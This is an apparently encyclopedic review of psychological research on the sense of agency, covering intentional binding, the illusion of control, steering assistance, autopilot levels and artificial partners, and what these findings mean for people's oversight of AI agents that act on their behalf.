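# Sense of agency over actions carried out by AI, and what it means for human oversight

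## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It accompanies most of what people do, but they seldom notice it unless something goes wrong. When people delegate a task to another person or system, it is less clear which actions they feel they control. For example, a woman asks an AI agent (a system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools) to book her four days in Lisbon in May for under €900. The agent compares flights, rules out those with long layovers, chooses a hotel by the river rather than one by the airport, adds breakfast and pays. That evening she tells a friend that she booked the trip, although the agent made these choices.

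Her sentence combines three things that psychologists distinguish. The first is the fact of who did what. She chose the destination, the month and the budget, and the software chose the rest. The second is the feeling of agency, the immediate, unreflective experience of having caused something, which she may or may not have had when the confirmation arrived. The third is the judgement of agency, the considered answer she gives when somebody asks whether she caused or controlled the result. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses these distinctions because the feeling may not match the facts. In a false positive, a person feels that they did something they did not do, as the woman would if she felt she had picked the riverside hotel, which she had never heard of. In a false negative, a person does something but does not feel that they did it, as she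 would if her budget ruled out every hotel but one and she felt that the software had chosen it.

The gap between what people do and what they feel they control is starker in some neurological and psychiatric disorders. After damage to the medial frontal lobes, patients with anarchic hand syndrome reach for nearby objects but experience the movement as involuntary. More rarely, some people with psychosis feel that their thoughts steer events they cannot influence. In court, a guilty verdict is in effect a third person's judgement of agency, and it can contradict what the defendant feels.

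Showing that a feeling of control is mistaken requires a separate measure of actual control, meaning how much the person's choices affect the outcome. For the Lisbon trip, one would have to know whether a different request would have changed the booking, and in which respects. Saying "I booked it" is not necessarily an error, since people also say they built a house when they hired a builder, and are understood. The wording becomes a problem only when the speaker, or someone relying on her, takes it to mean that she looked at the choices and could have changed them. That is why the sense of agency comes up in debates about meaningful human control, the standard that people must control a system well enough for its actions to reflect human reasons and be attributable to someone.

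### Prediction and inference

The comparator model, the more mechanical of the two main accounts, starts from bodily movement. When a person decides to press a switch, the brain sends a command to the muscles and, in parallel, a copy of it to an internal model of the limb or machine. The model uses the copy to predict how far the finger will travel, and that the switch will click and the light will come on. The brain then compares this prediction with what the senses detect. If the two match, the person experiences the movement and its effect as their own, while a large mismatch suggests another cause. Hermann von Helmholtz used the same idea in the 19th century to explain why the world does not seem to jump when the eyes move. The brain expects the image to shift and cancels the shift out.

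A well-known difficulty with the model is that a perfect match gives an output of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. People still perceive results that turn out as planned, as when a cook tastes a successful soufflé. They also often work out their part in an event only afterwards, using the same reasoning they apply to any other cause and effect.

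A rival account explains the sense of agency entirely by inference. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley argued that people feel they willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause, and that this interpretation need not match the real cause. The thought must come shortly before the event (priority), it must fit the event (consistency), and no other cause may be apparent (exclusivity). They give the example of someone who looks at a tree branch on a windless day and thinks it is about to move. It moves, and a little later the same thing happens again. Most people would begin to feel that they were moving the branch. The feeling would vanish if the branch had moved before the thought, if something else had moved instead, or if a lumberjack stood underneath pulling at the branch.

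To test priority, they sat each of 51 students opposite a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small toys. About every half minute they stopped, and each rated how far they had intended the stop, on a scale later converted to 0–100%. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On four trials the partner, following recorded instructions, forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the student heard either before or just after the stop. Students rated these forced stops as 52% intended on average, close to the 56% they gave stops they were free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. When students were free to choose where to stop, hearing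 a word did not draw them toward the object, so they probably contributed little to the forced stops.

This was a judgement of agency, and a largely mistaken one. The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Partners often failed to force the right stop, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The students also had their hands on a moving mouse, so some may have felt part of a joint movement, which is a less strange belief than that a thought moved the cursor. Later experiments did not involve participants' hands. In one part of *Everyday magical powers* (2006), spectators who had first pictured a peer succeeding at basketball shots were more likely to think they had influenced his success. Spectators send no motor command that moves the ball, so the comparator model has no predicted result to compare with the actual one. Wegner went on to study vicarious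 agency, a sense of agency over an action that someone or something else performed, using another person's arms in place of the participant's own.

Wegner and Wheatley also describe an experiment on the false negative. Students placed their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with a confederate's fingers on top, and had to answer easy questions by sensing the confederate's unconscious muscle movements. The confederate heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, plainly from their own knowledge, but still credited the confederate with 37% of the influence. The presence of a plausible second agent was enough to reduce their sense of authorship.

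The two accounts differ over a machine that fulfils a stated wish. On the comparator model, the woman's brain predicted that letters would appear as she typed and that the message would be sent, but it made no sensory prediction about a particular flight or hotel. She should therefore feel agency over the message and little over the booking, however well the trip suits her. Fast and regular responses from a machine would strengthen the feeling, since an internal model can cover a familiar tool as well as an arm.

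Inference allows her a much stronger sense of agency. She wanted a trip and got one that fits what she asked for, so she should feel that she brought it about if the software stays in the background. That feeling should weaken if the screen shows the agent comparing hotels and explaining its preferences, because she then sees another possible cause. Timing complicates the prediction. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the longest allowable gap between thought and act is somewhere between three and thirty seconds. Three seconds is roughly how long the mind stays on one thing, and thirty is the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal. An agent that takes ten minutes exceeds both limits. But Wegner and Wheatley added that an old plan can still count if it comes back to mind just as the act happens, and a message reading "Your trip to Lisbon is confirmed" is well suited to bringing it back.

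### The illusion of control

The illusion of control is a related idea from research on gambling. The psychologist Ellen Langer defined it in 1975 as "an expectancy of personal success inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant" (quoted in *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery*). Her best-known finding was that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been handed one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Later writers have extended the term to lucky rituals and beliefs about skill, and in this broad sense it means feeling or judging that one has more control than one does.

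Having a choice, even an empty one, does not always make people feel more in control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find that it did, but the 17 experiments in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, with 10,825 participants, did not confirm this. In the first, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 5.49 and 5.45, and bets on the outcome did not differ either. Langer's ticket holders may have liked their tickets, or dreaded the regret of giving away a winner. Where a gap did appear, Klusowski and colleagues traced it to people who already believed that some options were luckier. These people took the option they thought lucky when they could choose and mostly missed it when they could not, so the gap reflected a belief they held before choosing.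 A menu of three equivalent hotels will therefore not necessarily give the woman an inflated sense of control, and any claim that it does needs separate evidence.

### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. Researchers ask participants to rate, on a scale, how much they agree with a statement such as "I felt like I was intentionally pressing the button". These ratings are judgements of agency, which have several weaknesses. "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that people may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that having to reflect on the experience may change it.

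To measure the feeling of agency without asking about it, researchers turned to the perception of time. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people watch a clock hand that turned once every 2.56 seconds and press a key whenever they liked. A tone followed 250 milliseconds (ms) later. Participants reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key in some blocks, and when they heard the tone in others. Compared with presses and tones that occurred alone, the press seemed 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the perceived gap between them shrank by 61 ms. Haggard and colleagues named this attraction intentional binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made participants' hands twitch, the twitch seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived gap grew. In a second experiment, with twelve people and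 a gap that stayed constant within each block, the tone's shift fell from 97 ms at a gap of 250 ms to 11 ms at 650 ms.

Many later studies drop the clock and ask participants directly how long the gap between action and tone was. If a participant presses a key, hears the tone 500 ms later and judges the gap to be 430 ms, her error is 430 − 500 = −70 ms, a compression. This figure is hard to interpret alone because some people underestimate every short interval, so she also judges the gap between two tones played by a computer. If she judges a 500 ms gap there to be 490 ms, her error without acting is −10 ms. The remaining −70 − (−10) = −60 ms is attributable to the difference between the two situations. In practice, researchers average over dozens of trials with gaps of several lengths.

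### Does binding measure agency?

The trouble is that pressing a key and hearing a beep differ in more than intention. The person knows when the press is coming, attends to it differently, and feels and sees the finger move. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post by one of the experimenters, describes an attempt to remove these differences with virtual reality. In the crucial condition, participants kept still, saw a replica of their own hand press a button and felt the button against the finger, but had neither the intention to move nor the bodily sensation of moving. Binding was as strong as when they really pressed. The experimenter concludes that binding does not require intentions, and that people draw any two events together in time once they take one to cause the other. That result is disputed. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024)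 reports a replication study of it, and the introduction to *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) mentions a recent replication attempt that did not reproduce the original finding.

The four new experiments in that paper raise a different worry, that binding may follow how closely people monitor an outcome rather than how much agency they feel. Seghezzi and colleagues had people play farmers who had to learn when to harvest a crop. Participants waited, pressed the space bar, heard a tone after 300, 600 or 900 ms, estimated the gap, and then learned whether they had harvested too early, too late or on time. As they settled on a waiting time, binding weakened, but only when the tone had no bearing on the task and the feedback was lenient enough that loosely timed presses still regularly earned "Perfect!". Binding did not weaken when the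 tone arrived together with the feedback. The press caused the tone on every trial, so people's actual control over it never changed. In other research, people's ratings of control tend to rise as they perform better. Seghezzi and colleagues think the sense of agency may really fade, relative to its early level, as an action becomes routine, but the results fit the monitoring explanation just as well.

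*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) directly compared human and computer partners, and it separates agency ratings from binding most clearly. The study recruited 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor toward one of two virtual buttons, and pressing a button set off a tone. Students either controlled the cursor alone or shared it with another student. When they shared it, the cursor sat at the midpoint between their hands, and each arm pulled its holder toward that point. In the computer condition, the software picked a button at random, kept to that choice, and in effect dragged the student's hand through the press. At the end, the students rated their agency in each condition from −3 to +3.

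| Who moved the cursor | Agency rating | 300 ms judged as | 500 ms judged as | 700 ms judged as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 314 ms | 489 ms | 682 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 387 ms | 507 ms | 661 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 341 ms | 491 ms | 632 ms |

The students' ratings were about right, since they had very little control with the computer and reported very little. Their time estimates, however, showed no overall difference between the conditions across the three gaps, and at 500 ms the estimates with the computer and alone were 2 ms apart. A researcher who had only the estimates could not have told that the students' sense of control had collapsed. Woolford and Suzuki's explanation is that binding reflects predictability, and that the computer moved so smoothly and regularly that students could tell when the press would come even though they did not decide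 it. They concede that some students may have followed the computer's lead on purpose, which would count as acting intentionally. Shared control also pulled estimates toward the middle of the range, a sign that students were less sure of the timing, and comparing averages does not show this.

But binding was related to agency when both partners were human. Students who said they had intentionally pressed the shared button showed clearly stronger binding, relative to their own solo estimates, than students who said they had not. Partners who led the movement also showed stronger binding than those who followed. The students' ratings could not be compared with binding in this way in the computer condition, because all but two students gave a negative rating.

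The accumulated studies provide broader support for keeping binding as a measure of agency. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 75 of them. The perceived shift of the action toward its effect was modest, and greater when the action was more voluntary. The shift of the effect toward the action was large and depended on volition, but also on the length of the delay, whether the outcome was pleasant, and which sense registered it. Other studies also support the link with agency, since binding weakens when someone coerces the participant and is smaller, though still present, when people watch another person act. Although binding reflects more than agency, it can still be useful if the two conditions being compared differ only in the factor of interest. Seghezzi and colleagues recommend checking whether the factor varied in each experiment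 is a plausible part of agency, and using explicit ratings alongside binding.

Binding also provides evidence in the debate over prediction and inference, and it suggests that both contribute to the sense of agency. In a 2008 experiment described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Moore and Haggard varied how often a key press produced a tone. When a tone was likely, people perceived the press as later than it was even on trials without a tone, which only prediction could explain. When a tone was unlikely, this shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so the tone had changed how people perceived a press that came before it.

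Binding is of little use for studying the Lisbon trip, because in the original study it had nearly disappeared at a delay of 650 ms, and the booking took minutes. In laboratory tasks of this type, the participant's press is also the only cause of a single tone, whereas a click on a travel website leads to a distant goal through a chain of steps. Few experiments have studied agency over such chains. A researcher who wants to know whether the woman feels that she booked her trip will mostly have to ask her, and then find out separately how much of it she decided.

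## Steering assistance that makes people feel more in control

In computer steering tasks, researchers can compare how much control people say they felt with how much they had, because the software logs every command and whether it took effect. In several of these experiments, software corrected people's steering, which reduced their influence over the movement but raised their ratings of control.

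Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square in a corner of the screen as fast as they could. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot by 10°, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the 60 trials, every key press counted. In the other half, the computer helped by ignoring any press that would have turned the dot further from the square's direction when it was heading within 90° of it. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much control they had felt over the dot. Wen and colleagues didn't tell them about the assistance, only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control.

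The computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the 100 ms delay, 43.5% at 400 ms and 50.4% at 700 ms. At 100 ms, the assistance made no significant difference to the students' speed or ratings of control, even though they lost almost a third of their commands. At 400 and 700 ms, they reached the square sooner, used fewer key presses and rated their control higher than when every press worked. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond while it was heading for the square.

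Wen and colleagues attribute the rise to "goal-directed inference", in which people who reach their goal conclude that they must have been in control. In their statistical model, assistance had no direct link with the ratings (a coefficient of 0.00) and a small indirect one through better performance (0.13). This doesn't prove that better performance caused the higher ratings, because the researchers measured both without manipulating either. Performance was also not the only influence, since students with assistance at 400 ms did at least as well as they did alone at 100 ms but rated their control lower.

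Leaving success to chance gives a cleaner test. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had 22 people steer a similar dot to a target that switched between white and blue at random intervals. Reaching the target while it was white counted as a success, and reaching it while it was blue counted as a failure. People rated their control of the dot higher after a success, even though successful and failed trials took equally long and needed equally many key presses. Luck had therefore affected how they judged steering they had already finished.

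### How much help people can absorb

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) tested increasing levels of steering assistance to find the point at which ratings of control would fall. Two groups of 30 people used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a white bar, which slid unpredictably from side to side and changed width. Software removed a set share of the distance between the cursor and the centre. Participants did not know about the software. After each trial, they rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

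If *a* is the share of the error that the software removes, then

error on screen = (1 − *a*) × error of the hand.

If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, then at 90% automation, where *a* is 0.9, the cursor appears 10 pixels away. If the participant moves the stick far enough to add another 50 pixels of error, the cursor moves only 5 pixels further out. The participant's movements have a tenth of their normal effect, and the software uses the centre's position to remove the other 90% of the error.

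| Experiment | Share of error removed | A 100-pixel error appears as | Control rating compared with unaided steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −66% (hindrance) | 166 pixels | Lower |
| 1 | −33% (hindrance) | 133 pixels | No significant difference |
| 1 | 33% | 67 pixels | Higher |
| 1 | 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference |
| 1 | 100% | 0 pixels | Lower |
| 2 | 80% | 20 pixels | No significant difference |
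| 2 | 85% | 15 pixels | No significant difference |
| 2 | 90% | 10 pixels | No significant difference |
| 2 | 95% | 5 pixels | Lower |
| 2 | 100% | 0 pixels | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation strengthened the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeded 90%, and that a small contribution from the person may be enough to preserve it. The decline above 90% is well supported, since ratings at 95% were significantly lower than those at 90% and those for unaided steering. The evidence for a rise is weaker, because only the 33% level produced significantly higher ratings than unaided steering. The experiments detected no difference from unaided steering at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, but with 30 people per group they could have missed one. Even so, people whose hands had a tenth of their usual effect remarkably did not report a clear loss of control.

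When the software hindered participants, they rated their control lower. At −66%, it enlarged every error by two thirds, so the hand moved the cursor 1.66 times as far as usual. Participants therefore had more effect on the cursor, but they used it less successfully.

Ratings of performance kept rising with automation and were highest when the software did everything, but by then people no longer felt that the good tracking was their own doing. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people consider both the result and how well the cursor matches their hand, and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable. When help is modest, the mismatch between hand and cursor is hard to detect, so people go by the result, but when help is nearly total, the mismatch is too obvious to ignore. This would also explain why assistance raised ratings in the dot task only at the longer delays, where it was hard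 to tell which key press had caused which turn.

The procedure made the mismatch harder to notice than it would be outside the laboratory. The cursor stayed invisible for the first five seconds of each trial so that participants would not see it start moving by itself. It also vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second, so they could not let go and watch it move. The 90% threshold may therefore be specific to this task, as Ueda and colleagues acknowledge. In the recordings they show, the hand strayed further from the target as the help increased. That would matter if the software failed, because a participant whose hand is 100 pixels off target but who sees an error of 10 has little reason to correct the other 90.

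### When people know about the help

Participants might have given higher ratings only because they did not know the computer was helping. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura tested this in 2017 by repeating the dot task and telling participants before each trial whether the computer would assist. According to Oishi and colleagues' description of the experiment, participants still rated their control higher with assistance. Nakashima and Kumada (2022) note in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* that the effect also appeared when there was a long delay between action and outcome.

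This result rules out the simplest explanation, that people felt more in control because they didn't know a computer was helping. But participants who knew about the help may not have known which of their key presses it cancelled, so they may still have overestimated their own part. The illusion could also persist even when people know about it, as a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Or there may have been no illusion, because participants meant something by "control" that assistance does increase.

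Disclosed help looks less favourable when agency is measured by intentional binding. A review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014), describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people steer a mouse pointer to a target. Participants knew that the level of help varied. They clicked, heard a tone and estimated the interval between the two. Binding persisted under mild help but dropped significantly at medium and high levels. Since binding is a disputed measure of agency, the drop does not show that participants would have said they had less control.

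### Two meanings of "control"

When a driver with anti-lock brakes stamps on the pedal and holds it down, the system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second. The brakes don't follow her foot, but she can still steer, so she is right to say that the system gives her more control. The statement "The dot was under my control" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean either that the dot follows my hand movements or that it moves as I want.

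This difference determines whether the students in the 2015 experiment were mistaken. Their higher ratings were wrong if they meant that the dot obeyed their key presses, because fewer presses worked, but right if they meant that it went where they wanted, because it reached the square sooner. *Which controls which?*, a project description from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), takes the first view of semi-automated systems in general, saying that users mistake the machine's actions for their own and may feel responsible unnecessarily. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of how people interact with artificial agents, supports the second, noting that automation takes some control away from users but gives them more reliable control over outcomes.

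A later experiment suggests that the wording of the question matters. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), Wen, Yamashita and Asama used nearly the same task but asked 17 students how far their key presses had caused the dot to change direction. They told the students to give a lower rating whenever some presses failed, and a high one if the dot responded to every press, however late. In the assisted trials, the computer ignored about 32% of presses. This time, assistance lowered the ratings at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 ms and made no significant difference at 240, 400 and 480 ms, although it still got the dot to the square sooner at every delay from 160 ms up.

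This is what one would expect if the students in 2015 were rating whether the dot did what they wanted. But the comparison is imperfect because the students in 2017 also had to report whether the dot was late. Wen and colleagues think this drew the students' attention to individual key presses, and more than half of the students noticed that some presses did nothing. At the longest delays, good results may still have made up for the lost presses. In a second experiment, 16 other students steered without a destination while the computer ignored 32% of their presses at random, and their ratings fell at every delay.

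To feel in control, people seem to need both a good result and some visible connection between that result and what their hands are doing. In the joystick task, full automation moved the cursor exactly as participants wanted, yet they rated their control lower than when they steered unaided, so the ratings can't simply reflect whether the cursor did what they wanted.

People also have only weak control over getting what they want if nothing else could have happened. Suppose a student in the 2015 experiment had decided partway through to steer for a different corner. While the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the keys that would have turned it away did nothing. The software had reduced her control, but she would not find this out as long as she still wanted to reach the square. A high rating can therefore describe fairly how the trial went without being a good guide to what else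 she could have done.

Some ratings are wrong on either meaning. Nakashima and Kumada asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal, and told them that the circle would often stop regardless of what they did. It did so on 90 of the 105 trials in each block. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they felt they had stopped the circle themselves. The average was 6.80 when they had stopped it and 5.82 when the system had. On some of the system's trials the circle also flashed white at the key press, and the average rose to 6.08. Participants could not be sure which trials were which, so middling ratings may partly reflect guesswork. But the flash did not bring the circle any closer to the goal, and it never occurred on trials that participants controlled. It was therefore a sign that they had not stopped the circle, yet it raised their ratings by about a quarter of a point.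 The effect was small, but it is a clearer case of an illusion of control than the steering results.

People in such cases were wrong about the outcome, but not about having pressed the key. Illusions about one's own movements may be much harder to produce. Two experiments in *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) failed to induce one in healthy people.

A study to separate the two meanings would ask after every trial both "Did the dot respond to your key presses?" and "Did it go where you wanted?" It would also include people whose goals the software did not serve, perhaps by privately telling half the participants to steer for the opposite corner while the software kept blocking turns away from the square. If researchers kept the share of blocked presses equal, people who judge control by whether the dot responds to their presses should give similar ratings in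 both groups. People who judge it by whether they get what they want should give high ratings when the software helps them reach their goal and very low ones when it does not. Participants could also estimate how many of their presses had worked, and researchers could check the estimates against the log. A student who rates her control at nine out of nine but correctly estimates that half her presses did nothing is not mistaken about how often her presses worked.

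### From steering to asking

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) suggests that drivers keep their sense of agency if the car moves as they intend, even when its movement differs from what they would predict from their own steering. The simulator study *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* tested help with braking early when another car cut in, which a driver would presumably want to do anyway. The assistance reduced the usual trade-off between driving well and feeling in control.

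The woman who typed a request for an AI agent to book her trip to Lisbon had less direct control than a student tapping keys, and could not follow her influence from moment to moment as the student could. If people rely more on results when they are unsure how their actions affect the outcome, her judgement of how much control she had should depend heavily on how good the trip was. As with lucky success in the experiment by Oishi and colleagues, she might then claim more control over a booking that turned out well than over one that turned out badly, even if she had no more influence over it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning good or bad bookings to people who typed the same request.

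Participants in the steering tasks also kept their hands moving throughout, which may have sustained their sense of control when the software did most of the steering. She, by contrast, contributes nothing after sending her message, which resembles the full automation that lowered ratings. Her budget and dates still constrain the result, but her influence cannot be expressed as a percentage, as the hand's 10% effect on the cursor can. The steering software also corrected errors against a goal that everyone knew, whereas choosing a riverside hotel over one by the airport settles something she had left open. None of the steering experiments examined help of that kind.

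There is some evidence that people overrate their ability and performance after help with verbal tasks. It doesn't show that they feel more in control, because someone can overestimate their score and still know which answers came from the AI. A conference abstract by Weis and Kunde reports that people who had solved anagrams with the first letters supplied then overestimated how well they would do without them. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* covers a study in which people answered 20 questions with the help of AI. They thought they had got about 17 right, but the average was about 13.

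Unlike the software in the steering tasks, an AI agent can also explain itself. *The Influence of Sharing Intentions of Driving Assistance System*, a driving study by Okitsu, Wen and colleagues, examined situations where the system's help did not match what the driver intended. When the system announced its intention aloud, drivers reported a stronger sense of agency and more trust, and they drove better. On the inference account, the announcements should have weakened their sense of agency. A driver who hears such an announcement still has her hands on the wheel and can respond at once, unlike a traveller who reads an AI agent's explanation after it has paid for the hotel.

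## Autopilots and artificial partners that make people feel less in control

In the steering tasks, people steered throughout while software adjusted their movements. An autopilot takes over whole steps of a task, such as choosing a new course, and its user can usually tell which steps she still does herself. In the best-known experiment on this kind of automation, people felt less in control with each step they gave up.

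### Four levels of autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic. Participants watched the aircraft follow its planned route until another appeared in the way, circled in red. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved.

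The software always detected the conflict. The four levels differed in who carried out the remaining steps.

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full operator control) | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Software | Person | Person |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person |
| 4 (full automatic control) | Software | Software | Software |

Participants completed nine trials at each level. After every trial, they estimated the delay between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. At level 4, where they did not press a button, they instead estimated the time from the green light to the message. At the end of each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

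The ratings fell with each increase in automation, and the estimated delays grew longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker intentional binding. Levels 1 to 3 give the most informative comparison, because participants pressed the same button and waited through the same delays, and only what they had done beforehand differed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action, as well as seeing its result, contribute to the sense of agency. But participants who chose and set a heading were also busier than those who only pressed the button, and may have cared more about the outcome. Either difference could affect time estimates, and the experiment had no condition to rule them out.

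Automation changed the estimates at the two longer delays but made no significant difference at 750 ms. The effect at the longer delays is surprising because binding had almost disappeared at 650 ms in the original experiment. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding is strongest around the delay people expect from a given system. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a harmful food most readily when illness follows after a normal time for digestion. Alternatively, the experiment may have missed a small effect at 750 ms, since each person gave only three estimates for each combination of level and delay.

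Berberian and colleagues also found that higher ratings went with shorter time estimates, with an average correlation of −0.84 within each participant. They take this as support for binding as a measure of agency. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because each participant's correlation uses only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

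The ratings were roughly accurate, since people did less and reported causing less. Level 3 is harder to judge because the software decided where the aircraft turned, but it turned only if the participant pressed the button. A participant who took "causing the manoeuvre" to mean making it happen could reasonably have given herself a high rating.

### A partner that might act first

A machine can lower people's ratings of control even on occasions when it does nothing. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments in which a circle grew on the screen and participants pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost the fewest points by stopping it late, but lost the maximum if it turned red before they stopped it, at a size they could not predict.

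Participants tried to stop the growing circle alone in some blocks and with "Bobby" in others. Bobby, a program shown as a smiling face, could also stop the circle. It acted on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size. When participants stopped the circle themselves, they heard a tone, and about a second later the circle turned green. They held down the space bar for as long as they thought this gap had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues discarded the trials on which participants had not acted. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not intervene.

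| Condition | Control rating, experiment 1 (123 people) | Reproduced share of the gap, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 (102 people) | Reproduced share of the gap, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 98% | 71.6 | 89% |
| Bobby only watching | – | – | 69.7 | 87% |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 91% | 62.0 | 84% |

In both experiments, people reported less control when Bobby could act. When Bobby only watched, they felt about as much control as when they worked alone, and clearly more than when it could intervene. So the ratings fell because Bobby could intervene, not merely because a partner was on the screen.

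Binding, by contrast, appeared stronger when Bobby could act, since participants reproduced shorter gaps than when they were alone. The evidence for this increase is weaker. In the first experiment, a Bayesian analysis gave the difference only slight support. In the second, the gaps reproduced with the watching partner fell between those in the other two conditions and did not differ reliably from either. Le and colleagues conclude that binding grew only because the partner could act, but their data do not establish this.

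They explain the split by supposing that two processes run in parallel. Wondering whether Bobby will step in makes the decision harder, so people report less control. At the same time, participants with a partner can choose between acting and leaving it to Bobby, and earlier research links a wider choice of actions to stronger binding. The experiments measured neither process directly.

The drop of five to ten points in control ratings may be accurate, because each press made less difference on average when participants worked with Bobby. A circle that a lone participant failed to stop always turned red, whereas Bobby would have stopped some of the circles that its partner left alone. Participants could press the space bar whenever they liked in either condition, and had done so on the trials analysed, but their actual control depends on what would have happened if they hadn't pressed. Participants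 made a clearer error in the comparison condition of the first experiment, where they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average even though the circle stopped by itself and they could only watch.

Le and colleagues built on work by Ciardo and colleagues, whose participants had to stop a balloon inflating before it burst. They felt less in control when a robot could also stop the balloon, but not when a mechanical pump could. People may therefore need to see a machine as acting intentionally before it reduces their sense of agency. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, however, Bobby affected the ratings of people who generally attribute human qualities to machines no more than it affected anyone else's.

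### What drivers feel, and whether they step in

Drivers also report less agency when assistance is easy to notice. In a 2019 review, Wen and colleagues describe a simulator study in which software steered only when the car was leaving the road. Even this occasional help lowered drivers' agency ratings compared with manual driving.

Feeling responsible is different from feeling in control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a driving simulator at a fixed 50 km/h. In one mode, the driver and the software both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In the other, the software steered alone until the driver pushed against the wheel, and resumed about a second after the driver stopped pushing. Every automated trial included a failure in which the software steered towards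 a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers told drivers that the system could cause collisions and that they had to intervene.

Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference, but they reported more control when they shared the wheel continuously. George and colleagues note that telling drivers they were responsible seems to have been enough for them to accept it, even where the system's limitations might have kept them from fulfilling that responsibility. A driver's strong feeling of responsibility is therefore not evidence that the driver had much control. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary because the sample was small and came mostly from a university.

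Accepting responsibility also does not mean that a driver will take back control. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating an autonomous vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to regain control if something went wrong. The stakes may matter more. *Willingness to take responsibility* (Ju and Kim, 2024) reports surveys in which 88.2% of respondents chose to take over when the car was about to sacrifice the driver, but only 59.4% did when it was about to sacrifice a group of pedestrians. These studies recorded intentions and answers to imagined emergencies, which may differ from what people do at the wheel.

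### The out-of-the-loop problem

Engineers have worried about passive supervision for decades. They call operators "out of the loop" when automation has removed them so far from a process that they have trouble noticing faults, understanding the system's state and deciding what to do next. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how this happens with systems that very rarely fail, whose operators seldom need to intervene but must do so at critical moments. This matters for AI because human oversight depends on people being able to notice a system's failures and stop or correct them.

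A reduced sense of agency may explain the poor performance. On this account, automation makes people feel less in control, so they monitor less closely and step in late. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* calls agency a "potential mediator", and "potential" is the right word because researchers have tested some parts of this explanation much better than others.

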